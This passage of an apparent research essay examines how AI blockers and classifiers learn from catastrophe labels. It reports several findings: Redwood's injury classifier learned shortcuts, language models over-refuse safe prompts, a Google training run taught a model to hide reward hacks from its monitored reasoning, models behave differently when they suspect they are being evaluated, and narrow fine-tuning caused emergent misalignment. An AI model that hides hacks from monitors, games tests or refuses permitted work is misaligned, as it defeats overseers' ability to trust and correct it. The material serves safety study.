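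The four sentences in ordinary stories that at least one version of the classifier missed also look like failures of understanding, if they are failures at all. In one, a character who is content not to die forgotten sighs, "Not like Alex," which the researchers thought clearly implied a death. In another, someone tells a man called Logan that he hadn't looked so good the last time they met. The researchers thought Logan had probably been hurt or ill but might just have been drunk.

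It is unclear whether the classifier relied on violent words. None of the four examples mentions an injury outright, which might suggest that it did, but the sentence about the man with the exploding eyes is full of violent words, which counts against the idea. A list of mistakes can suggest which feature a model uses, but confirming it requires deliberately varying the cases.

Quintin Pope, commenting on Ziegler's post, tried the same passage on GPT-3, a much larger language model. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but correctly when Pope had it go through the passage one sentence at a time. Pope suspected that the pleasant opening had distracted the model. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a passage built to defeat one model will be easier for a different one, which is true but doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed the direct question.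 Pope tested only one passage, with a slightly adjusted prompt, but the result does show that a model can have the knowledge needed for a correct verdict and not use it.

The most likely true shortcut in Redwood's project came from the passages contractors wrote to fool the classifier. Training on them made the classifier harder to fool, but Ziegler suspected that much of the gain came from learning to recognize signs that a passage had been written to deceive it. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. More than half of their passages did contain injuries, so the odd wording these tactics produced became a fairly good predictor of the injury label.

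A classifier that had learned this would do well against the next batch from the same contractors but be no safer against a different kind of attack. The unchanged failure rate on ordinary stories fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the whole test had only two or three misses, so an improvement would have been almost impossible to detect.

The way the team found its first training examples may have created another shortcut. Injuries were rare in the stories, so the team used keyword rules to find promising passages. For example, "sliced" was a good sign if a weapon such as a sword appeared nearby and no food such as bread did. Any search like this makes the chosen words coincide with injuries more often in the training data than in the world. The team reduced the risk by replacing the final sentence of each passage with one from the language model and having people label the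 result, so the words that triggered the search were often no longer in the sentence being labelled.

Each of the three explanations needs a different test. Engineers can check the labels and train again, as Saunders and Sastry's team did. They can also give the same labels to a larger model and see whether the failures disappear. If both the labels and the model are good, the remaining way to detect a shortcut is to find or build cases where it would lead to a different label than the overseer's reason would.

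### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Language models can learn a feature that is broader than the developers' reason for training it. Developers train them to refuse requests that would help somebody do harm, but the models also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. Researchers call this *over-refusal*, and it corresponds to a false positive in a blocker.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to test whether models refuse safe prompts that merely sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. One version of Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, completely refused more than a third of the safe prompts. The researchers attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The paired design makes that conclusion reasonable, because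 the alarming word stays the same while the danger changes.

A larger benchmark, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The models that rejected the most toxic prompts generally also rejected the most harmless ones. A model whose refusals tracked actual danger could reject the toxic prompts and still answer the harmless ones, so the pattern suggests that many developers made their models safer by lowering a threshold on an imperfect feature, much as Redwood did. Wrongful refusals can do more harm here than in Redwood's case, because Redwood's system could write another sentence, while a person with a legitimate medical question may have nowhere else to go.

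More recent figures from deployed filters look far better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's replies. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

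These numbers show that the filters rarely bother people, which is what a company needs to know. They are much weaker evidence about which feature the filters use, because few ordinary requests put a harmless question in alarming terms. If one request in a thousand did so and a filter refused half of those, these refusals would still be only 0.05% of all requests. Like the held-back frames from the imaginary town, average traffic hardly ever includes the cases that could reveal a shortcut.

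Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-related properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. Later reinforcement learning seemed to matter less. If that holds for refusals, the choice of examples matters a great deal. When nearly every refusal in a set follows a violent word and nearly every helpful reply follows a bland one, either the violent word or the labeller's reason could explain each refusal.

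### A penalty that reached the wrong behaviour

Although a classifier gains nothing from its own mistakes, an agent in training can benefit from them, because training strengthens whatever behaviour brings more reward and fewer penalties. If a penalty depends on a sign of bad behaviour, the agent can avoid it either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it without the sign.

Google published a measured example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The example comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google meant to penalize reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended, but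 the penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

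If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the figures together suggest that silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. This is approximate because Google counted features of solutions, not hacks directly. The much larger drop in hacking terms may also partly reflect milder wording when the model still mentioned the hack.

At the beginning of the run, nearly nine hacks in ten came with a mention, so "the model hacks" and "the model writes about hacking" were nearly the same feature. The prior determines which of the two a blocker learns. For an agent, the reward also matters, because the agent can leave out the mention without losing reward, but if it gives up the hack, it loses the good grade the hack would have earned. Training will therefore tend to remove the mention first.

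In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than the model's growing skill. But this was one small run, and its penalty was not a catastrophe label from a human overseer, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

The penalties in the blocking procedure create the same kind of pressure. Training can produce fewer catastrophic proposals, or catastrophic proposals that the blocker doesn't detect, as happened in the corner of the Road Runner screen. Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz thinks that developers have not so far applied enough of this pressure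 to seriously damage monitoring in practice, but that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable for other reasons.

A system that follows Google's policy does not penalise the agent for blocked actions. The blocker still works as a check, but the agent learns none of the overseer's judgements from it.

### The same label for different reasons

There are often several reasons behind the labels, even when everybody agrees on the verdict. So far we have assumed only one.

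*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) provides direct evidence of this. In natural language inference (NLI), a person judges whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked people to explain their labels for 122 pairs of statements and collected 1,415 explanations. People sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. The task doesn't involve danger, so the study can't show how often this happens with catastrophes, but judgements about harm leave at least as much room for it.

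Redwood's definition of injury also allowed labellers to give the same answer for different reasons. A contractor who thought Logan had been wounded and one who thought he had been ill would both have answered yes. Measures of agreement such as kappa compare only the answers, so they would count the two as agreeing fully.

When labellers have different reasons for their labels, what a classifier can learn depends on whether the training data includes cases where those reasons lead to different labels. Suppose that 60% of the overseers of a delivery van block collisions because somebody could get hurt, and 40% because the company would have to pay for the damage. If every collision in the record would injure a person and damage property, the overseers all give the same labels, and nobody could tell from the labels that there were two reasons. A classifier could learn either reason, or some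 mixture that no overseer had in mind.

We can now add cases that separate the reasons, each labelled by one randomly chosen overseer. The label is "catastrophic" 60% of the time when the van is about to knock somebody down without damaging anything, and 40% of the time when it is about to crush an expensive empty car. A classifier that predicts the labels as well as possible will score these cases 0.6 and 0.4, although no overseer was in doubt about either. The scores measure how many overseers hold each reason, but they could easily be mistaken for uncertainty about the danger.

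The threshold then determines whose reasons count. At 0.5, the blocker stops the van from hitting the person but lets it crush the car, so it ignores the smaller group. Taking a majority vote on each case before training would have the same effect. At 0.002, a threshold like Redwood's, the blocker stops both. In principle, it would also stop anything that more than one overseer in 500 objected to, including actions that nearly everyone finds harmless. An engineer who lowers the threshold to avoid false negatives may not realize that this also gives very small minorities a veto.

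A single overseer can have several reasons as well. Someone may block a car for heading towards a cyclist, turning onto a railway line or driving into floodwater, and the label is the same each time. The blocker can learn three separate patterns without learning that a threat to life connects them, because nothing in the data rewards it for finding the connection. Each pattern also needs its own examples. In Pong, 120 catastrophes were enough to teach one simple rule. The same number spread over ten unrelated dangers would average twelve each, and a danger the agent rarely met might have none.

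## What must hold for labels to apply in new situations

A catastrophe label records a verdict on one action in one situation. Suppose an overseer lets a self-driving car cross a junction at full speed because the police have closed the side street for a race. The system stores the camera images, the action and the label "acceptable". The next day the side street is open and the cameras show the same view, but the same action could kill somebody.

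The overseer was right, but the verdict depended on a road closure outside the picture, so a blocker that copied it perfectly would still fail. Other verdicts depend on how well the car brakes, as on the icy road, or on which cases happened to come up while the overseer was watching.

The most cautious way to reuse a label is to apply it only when exactly the same situation recurs. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, do this with a shared list. Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action, the system adds the state and action to the list, and no agent in the group may take that action in that state again. If the entries are correct, the list never blocks anything harmless.

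Even this method assumes that one rule determines which actions are safe in which states across all the agents' environments. The junction satisfies that assumption only if the state includes the road closure as well as what the cameras capture. So the record has to contain everything the verdict depended on. The list is also useless where no state occurs twice, as on a real road. There, a label has to cover situations that differ from the one the overseer judged.

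### What the author of a rule had in mind

Rules have the same problem in situations their author never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly. She expects Rob to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt. If Rob then encounters lava, which her terrain detector was never exposed to, the reward gives lava an arbitrary value and Rob may drive into it.

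They propose that Rob should treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only for the kind of place she designed it for. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would really value in the training environment:

P(*r̃* | *r*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

Here *r̃* is the reward Alice wrote, *r*\* is what she wants, and *M* is the environment she had in mind. *V* is how well the behaviour that *r̃* produces in *M* scores under *r*\*, and *β* measures how skilled she is at writing rewards. Rob infers *r*\* from *r̃*. Because *M* contains no lava, *V* is the same whether Alice hates lava or loves it, so her reward doesn't change Rob's beliefs about lava.

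Rob also needs a sensible way to act on that uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. One route takes three steps, one of them over lava, and the other takes seven steps over dirt. Rob considers three values for a step on lava equally likely.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
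| Over the lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Around it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If Rob maximizes average reward, it crosses the lava as though it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have Rob choose the route with the best worst-case reward.

The tests used simulated grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot had a ready-made detector for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the reward literally did worse because there was a good chance that the classifier had mistaken at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour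 planned on the classifier's categories. Those categories are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder for the robot to work out what it should be unsure about.

In another test, two sets of sensors agreed about everything on the training map but disagreed about some squares on the test map. The cautious robot went to a target that both sets recognized. The equivalent rule in the imaginary town blocks if the car would hit a person or drive over an occupied crossing.

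Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method to avoid what its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot's prior must also include something close to what the designer really wants. The experiments used simulated designers, so the results don't show how well the assumption about *β* describes real people.

A blocker used in the ordinary way resembles the literal-minded Rob, because it allows any action with a low score, even in situations unlike any the overseer judged. On the alternative reading, a thousand "acceptable" labels from lava-free maps are no evidence that lava is acceptable.

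One remedy is to collect specifications from several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as evidence about a single true reward. The method assumes that the written rewards are independent of each other given the true reward. If an overseer overlooks cyclists in every town, labels from ten towns will repeat the same mistake, and a learner that assumes independence will become more confident in that mistake.

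Better learning algorithms may not help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) asks whether an image classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them has a bad algorithm or has drawn the best conclusion its training data support. It suggests comparing the classifier with an idealized predictor whose performance is an upper limit for any accessible predictor. If the ideal predictor makes the same mistake, the algorithm isn't at fault, and researchers should work out what extra knowledge leads people to the better answer. In Alice's case, people know what lava does to robots, but Rob can't learn that from a map without lava.

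### Local generalization and asking for help

A learner that has to go beyond the cases it was shown needs some limit on how wrong it can be. Plaut and colleagues provided one in their 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe. At each step, an agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do in *x*. This differs from a catastrophe label because the mentor supplies an action rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

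Write *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action in *x*, and *μ*(*x*, *y*) for the chance that action *y* avoids a catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives the agent's chance of getting through the whole run. The agent never sees *μ*, since in real life people find out whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some fixed number *L* and any two situations *x* and *x′*,

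|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖.

The left side is what the agent loses in *x* by reusing an action the mentor chose in *x′*. The right side is *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the action raises the risk of catastrophe at that step by at most one percentage point.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in another.

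For example, suppose *L* is 1 and an agent asks 1,000 times in a run with a million steps and 10,000 sections. The agent learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Local generalization keeps the average risk from each mistake down to 1 in 40,000, but together the mistakes leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if it knows *L* and every situation in advance.

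The positive result rests on the assumption that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of fairly simple rules, which excludes a mentor this erratic. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class. Rules of the form "brake if anybody is within *d* metres" have a VC dimension of only 1, because no such rule brakes for somebody 30 metres away but drives on towards somebody at 10 metres. In the impossible case, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

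The proof also has to deal with an adversary who picks the situations. The adversary could keep every new case in doubt by always choosing a distance halfway between the nearest one at which the mentor drove on and the farthest one at which the mentor braked. Plaut and colleagues allow either of two solutions. If the situations are spread out enough that no small group of them comes up too often, a finite VC dimension is sufficient. Otherwise, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

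Under these conditions, their algorithm tracks how well each candidate rule has predicted the mentor's actions and usually follows one with a good record. Before acting, it finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor for help. Following rules with good records keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each mistake. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

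These theorems support asking for help in unfamiliar situations, but they do not prove that a blocker trained on labels is safe. A mentor who brakes shows the agent a safe action, whereas a "catastrophic" label on keeping the same speed rules out one action and leaves the agent to find another. In the blocking procedure, the closest equivalent to the mentor's demonstration is the overseer's substitute action, if the system records it.

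The guarantee also doesn't require the agent to learn anyone's values. Since the agent never sees *μ*, it behaves the same way whatever *μ* is, and the guarantee holds for every *μ* that satisfies the assumption. One mentor might brake to protect pedestrians and another to protect the car's paint. If both would brake in the same situations, the agent will be almost as safe as either mentor by that mentor's own standards, without learning why the mentor brakes.

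The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some errors are permanent. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do both in an unknown, high-stakes environment with no resets after mistakes.

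The requests become rarer very slowly, though. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps with a request falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the length of the run. With *n* = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound falls to one request per hundred steps only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

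### What counts as similar

These results depend on how the agent measures distance. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would place two spots with very different risks close together. They answer that a better encoding would place them far apart. The agent must compute distances in that encoding perfectly, though it doesn't need to know the encoding itself. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

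Two road scenes show how demanding this requirement is. In the first, an empty cardboard box lies in the car's path at noon, and the mentor drives over it. In the second, the box, light and road are the same, but a child is hiding inside the box with one shoe sticking out, and the mentor brakes.

Suppose the agent compares camera images pixel by pixel. Each image has a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the shoe changes 400 of them. The distance between the images with and without the hidden child is then at most √400 = 20. If dusk darkens every pixel by 0.2, the distance between the images of the empty box at noon and at dusk is √(1,000,000 × 0.2²) = 200. The image of the empty box at noon is therefore at least ten times closer to the image with the hidden child than to the image of the empty box at dusk.

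Local generalization can still hold here, but only with an *L* so large that it is nearly useless. If driving on would almost certainly kill the child, *L* must be at least about 1/20. The agent then needs a past example within a distance of 0.2 to keep the possible loss below one percentage point. Dusk is a thousand times that distance away, so the agent would have to ask about the empty box again after almost any change in the light.

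A better measure would give a lot of weight to whether somebody could be hurt and very little to brightness. The agent could then recognize the empty box at dusk as familiar and the shoe as new, and it would need to ask far fewer questions. But whoever built that measure has already told the agent that people matter and lighting doesn't, so much of the value content is in the measure before the overseer labels anything.

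Braking needlessly at the empty box would do far less harm than driving on when the child is there. A mentor who braked for every box would satisfy local generalization for these two scenes, even if the agent compares them by their pixels, because braking is safe in both. Overseers can therefore make their verdicts safer to reuse by being more cautious. However, this creates more false positives, and the record no longer shows that they don't care about the box.

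### A guess about where catastrophes are

An agent that asks about unfamiliar situations can ask only once it meets them. Engineers can instead search for dangerous cases before deployment, in a simulator or by having an overseer judge invented cases, so that failures hurt nobody. But if one situation in a million leads to a catastrophe, they need about a million random tries to find one.

The search goes faster if the engineers have some idea of where to look. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of all catastrophes that happen in situation *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the probability that a given try tests *x*. An older requirement than local generalization is that the guess *g* must contain a *grain of truth*:

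*g*(*x*) ≥ *q*(*x*) / *a* for every *x*,

where *a* is a number that isn't too large. The guess may be mostly wrong. With *a* = 100, at least one try in a hundred still finds a catastrophe, compared with one in a million for random tries. If a certain kind of catastrophe makes up a tenth of the total, the search finds an example about once in every thousand tries or more often.

The requirement fails completely for a danger nobody suspects. If *g* gives no probability to children hiding in boxes, the search will never test that case. The guess *g* must also suit every policy the engineers might deploy, because different policies fail in different places. A search designed around the usual way the agent dies in Road Runner could easily have missed the corner of the screen where the agent later learned to wait for the coyote.

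A label can protect people from a new danger only if someone has already thought to look in roughly the right place. The knowledge of where to look has to come from outside the labels, as does the measure of distance.

### Agents trained in a few environments

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested how well agents avoid a danger they already know when it appears in a new place. Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earned +1, touching the lava earned −1, and running out of time earned nothing. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and had to explore.

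The researchers trained agents on up to 1,000 layouts and tested them on new ones. The rules, goal and danger stayed the same, and only the positions changed. Agents that performed perfectly on the training layouts still drove into lava on new ones, even after training on all 1,000.

A blocker trained on automatic records of which actions had ended in lava, with no human overseer, significantly reduced these catastrophes. Averaging the outputs of nine separately trained networks also reduced them significantly, because the networks often made different mistakes. But with more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than agents without one. The researchers suggest the blocker may have stopped too many harmless moves.

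They then moved to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' decisions barely reduced catastrophes on new levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect timing explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, while in CoinRun the agent jumps, can't turn back in mid-air, and lands in the lava several steps later.

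The five agents were more useful as a warning system. Each estimated its future reward, and the researchers combined the average estimate with the amount of disagreement to decide when to call a person. When the agents had trained on only 10 levels and were tested on 1,000 new ones, including disagreement improved warnings of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead may also come too late, because an agent already in mid-air can no longer avoid the catastrophe.

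These networks were small and trained from scratch, so their results are weak evidence of how often a large modern model would fail in a new setting. Later theorems on local generalization provide a firmer basis for asking for help when uncertain, by stating conditions under which asking is enough. They use distance from past cases instead of the disagreement that Kenton and colleagues used.

A safety test can itself be an unusual environment, which is also a problem for developers of current models. These models often suspect that they are being tested, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

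Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of cases from real use.

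All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but success did depend on what the model thought was being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, and 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case a warning might look like something to ignore.

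The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, an overseer who labelled only the test runs would have blocked many actions that came from a wrong guess about the test. An agent might seldom propose those actions in real use, where it has less reason to make such guesses.

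## How much labels add when the learner already has human concepts

A language model may already have a rough measure of similarity and a rough guess about where danger lies, neither of which the labels supply. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe and judge injuries, thefts and betrayals. If the model has learned a concept close to the overseer's, the labels only have to distinguish it from the model's other concepts.

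### Choosing from a million concepts

Suppose a learner starts with a million concepts, one of which matches the overseer's, and considers them all equally likely. Picking out the right one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Twenty labels would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts, but an overseer who labels cases as they come up will usually need more.

For ordinary labels, the number depends on how often the rival concepts disagree with the overseer's. Assume that the overseer makes no mistakes and labels *N* cases chosen at random, and that every rival gives the wrong verdict on at least a share *d* of such cases. A particular rival then fits all *N* labels with a probability of at most (1 − *d*)^*N*. To keep the chance that any rival fits them all below 1%, it is enough that

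1,000,000 × (1 − *d*)^*N* ≤ 0.01.

| How often each rival disagrees with the overseer's concept | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 27 |
| 1 case in 10 | 175 |
| 1 case in 20 | 360 |
| 1 case in 100 | 1,833 |
| 1 case in 100,000 | 1.84 million |
| Never | No number is enough |

A longer list requires few extra labels. With disagreement on one case in ten, a billion concepts would need 241 labels instead of 175. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough if the overseer's concept is on the list and its rivals disagree with it often enough on the labelled cases. The rule about crossings in the imaginary town belongs in the last row because it never disagreed with the rule about people.

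In this picture, the labels select value content that the model already has. For example, 20 bits of labels can pick out a concept of injury that covers frostbite, even if the overseer never labelled a case of frostbite. The entropy limit on the labels still holds, because the model learned from human writing that frostbite is an injury. But if that writing gives a distorted picture of harm, the labels may select the distortion too.

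A learner that starts from pixels has no such list. The Pong blocker had to learn its rule from images. The agents that Kenton and colleagues trained from scratch still moved into lava on new layouts after training on 1,000 others.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much a human-like starting point helps. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each was. A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions. After each choice, it received a score close to that action's human rating. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

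The program used a language model's table of how similar the actions were to one another, and the researchers repeated the experiment with tables from many models. The closer a table was to people's judgements of similarity, the fewer immoral actions the program chose, both while it was learning and on the unseen actions. In a simulated version of the experiment, a program whose table differed enough from human judgements did worse than one that ignored similarity.

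These ratings were more detailed than a yes or no, and the unseen actions were of the same general kind as the others. More human-like representations also may not always help. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found that models learned better from a few examples when their representations were either very similar or very dissimilar to people's than when they were in between.

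### Few labels, new languages and new kinds of harm

In a more recent experiment, a few labels were enough to make use of something a model had already learned. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open language models that refuse most harmful requests in English but answer many in languages such as Swahili and Khmer. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages common online, but 43.9% in six that are rare online.

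To test whether the models failed to recognize harm in the rarer languages, the researchers took a model's average internal activity on harmful requests in the ten common languages and subtracted its average on harmless ones. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new request's position along it serves as a harm score. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarer languages, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in those languages than in the common ones, so a threshold set on the common languages was often badly placed for the rarer ones.

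One or two labelled requests of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. Using the same few examples to work out a new direction from scratch usually gave worse results. The new labels therefore had to supply only one number, the threshold. The direction came from hundreds of labelled requests in each of the ten common languages, and from whatever the model had learned before that.

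Accuracy on other collections of harmful requests varied by model. The best classifier for Google's Gemma 2 averaged 93% across harmful and harmless requests on one collection and 90% on another. A classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.1 reached only 77% and 71%, even with an example from the new collection.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had much less success with a similar method in *False Sense of Security*. They trained small classifiers on language models' internal activity to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and instructions. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-back requests from the same collections but fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections. One classifier, built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, caught 1.2% of the requests in one new collection and none in another.

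The researchers then made the requests harmless but kept their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these. When another model reworded the harmless requests, the classifiers correctly passed most of them. The harmful and ordinary requests in the training data came from separate collections, and the labels mainly marked a difference in style.

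The language models may well have contained a concept of harm too, but the labels fit the style equally well. A model trained on more human writing has more good concepts available, and also more ready-made shortcuts. The two studies' results may differ partly because they examined different layers. Aziz and colleagues used a middle layer where removing the harm direction sharply reduced refusals, so the model was evidently using that direction to decide whether to refuse. Wang, Wei and colleagues mostly used the last layer.

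*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on large labelled collections. The classifier did well on most kinds of risk left out of its training, with copyright violations as the main exception. It may have learned to detect something like danger to people, which copying a film doesn't involve, but the difference could also be that requests to copy things are worded differently. A direct test of whether catastrophe labels transfer would be to train a classifier on a few hundred cases of one kind of harm, such as injury, and test it on another, such as blackmail.

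### Narrow lessons that change broad behaviour

Training on a narrow task can change a language model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

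Those examples were complete answers, which contain far more information than a yes or no. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score, which is closer to a label. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in one of four areas, such as car maintenance or health, and the model again became misaligned in other areas.

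One suggestion is that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already represent it. A model trained on a lot of fiction and argument has learned about many kinds of character, including villains. Since a villain would give bad car advice, rewarding that advice can make the model act like a villain in other ways too.

The same researchers also largely reversed the change. After insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Some misbehaviour remained on a wider set of tests. This is encouraging for catastrophe labels, because a model trained to avoid a few hundred labelled harms might also become more careful about harms nobody labelled.

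However, the examples don't determine which broad trait will change. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the code was nearly the same under both framings, but it implied different things about the person who wrote it. Catastrophe labels are similarly ambiguous. A hundred refusals of dangerous requests could come from an assistant that doesn't want anybody to get hurt or from one that only wants to avoid a lawsuit, and human writing contains plenty of characters of both kinds.

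Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much eight kinds of misbehaviour increased, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same overall rate of misaligned answers. In 68% of these pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.2.

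The result also depended heavily on the learner. Averaged over the same 13 datasets, misbehaviour rose by 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B and by 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The training method may have reached only part of the Qwen model, which has an unusual design, so it may be less resistant than this suggests. Still, nobody could have predicted such different results from the training examples alone.

Written descriptions of values don't help much with such predictions either. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models towards one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's published guidelines for its models. One training method used 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer fit the chosen value better.

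The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activity while it applied the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible for this type of comparison was about 0.89. An overseer who wants to know what else a set of labels will change therefore has to examine the model as well as the labels.

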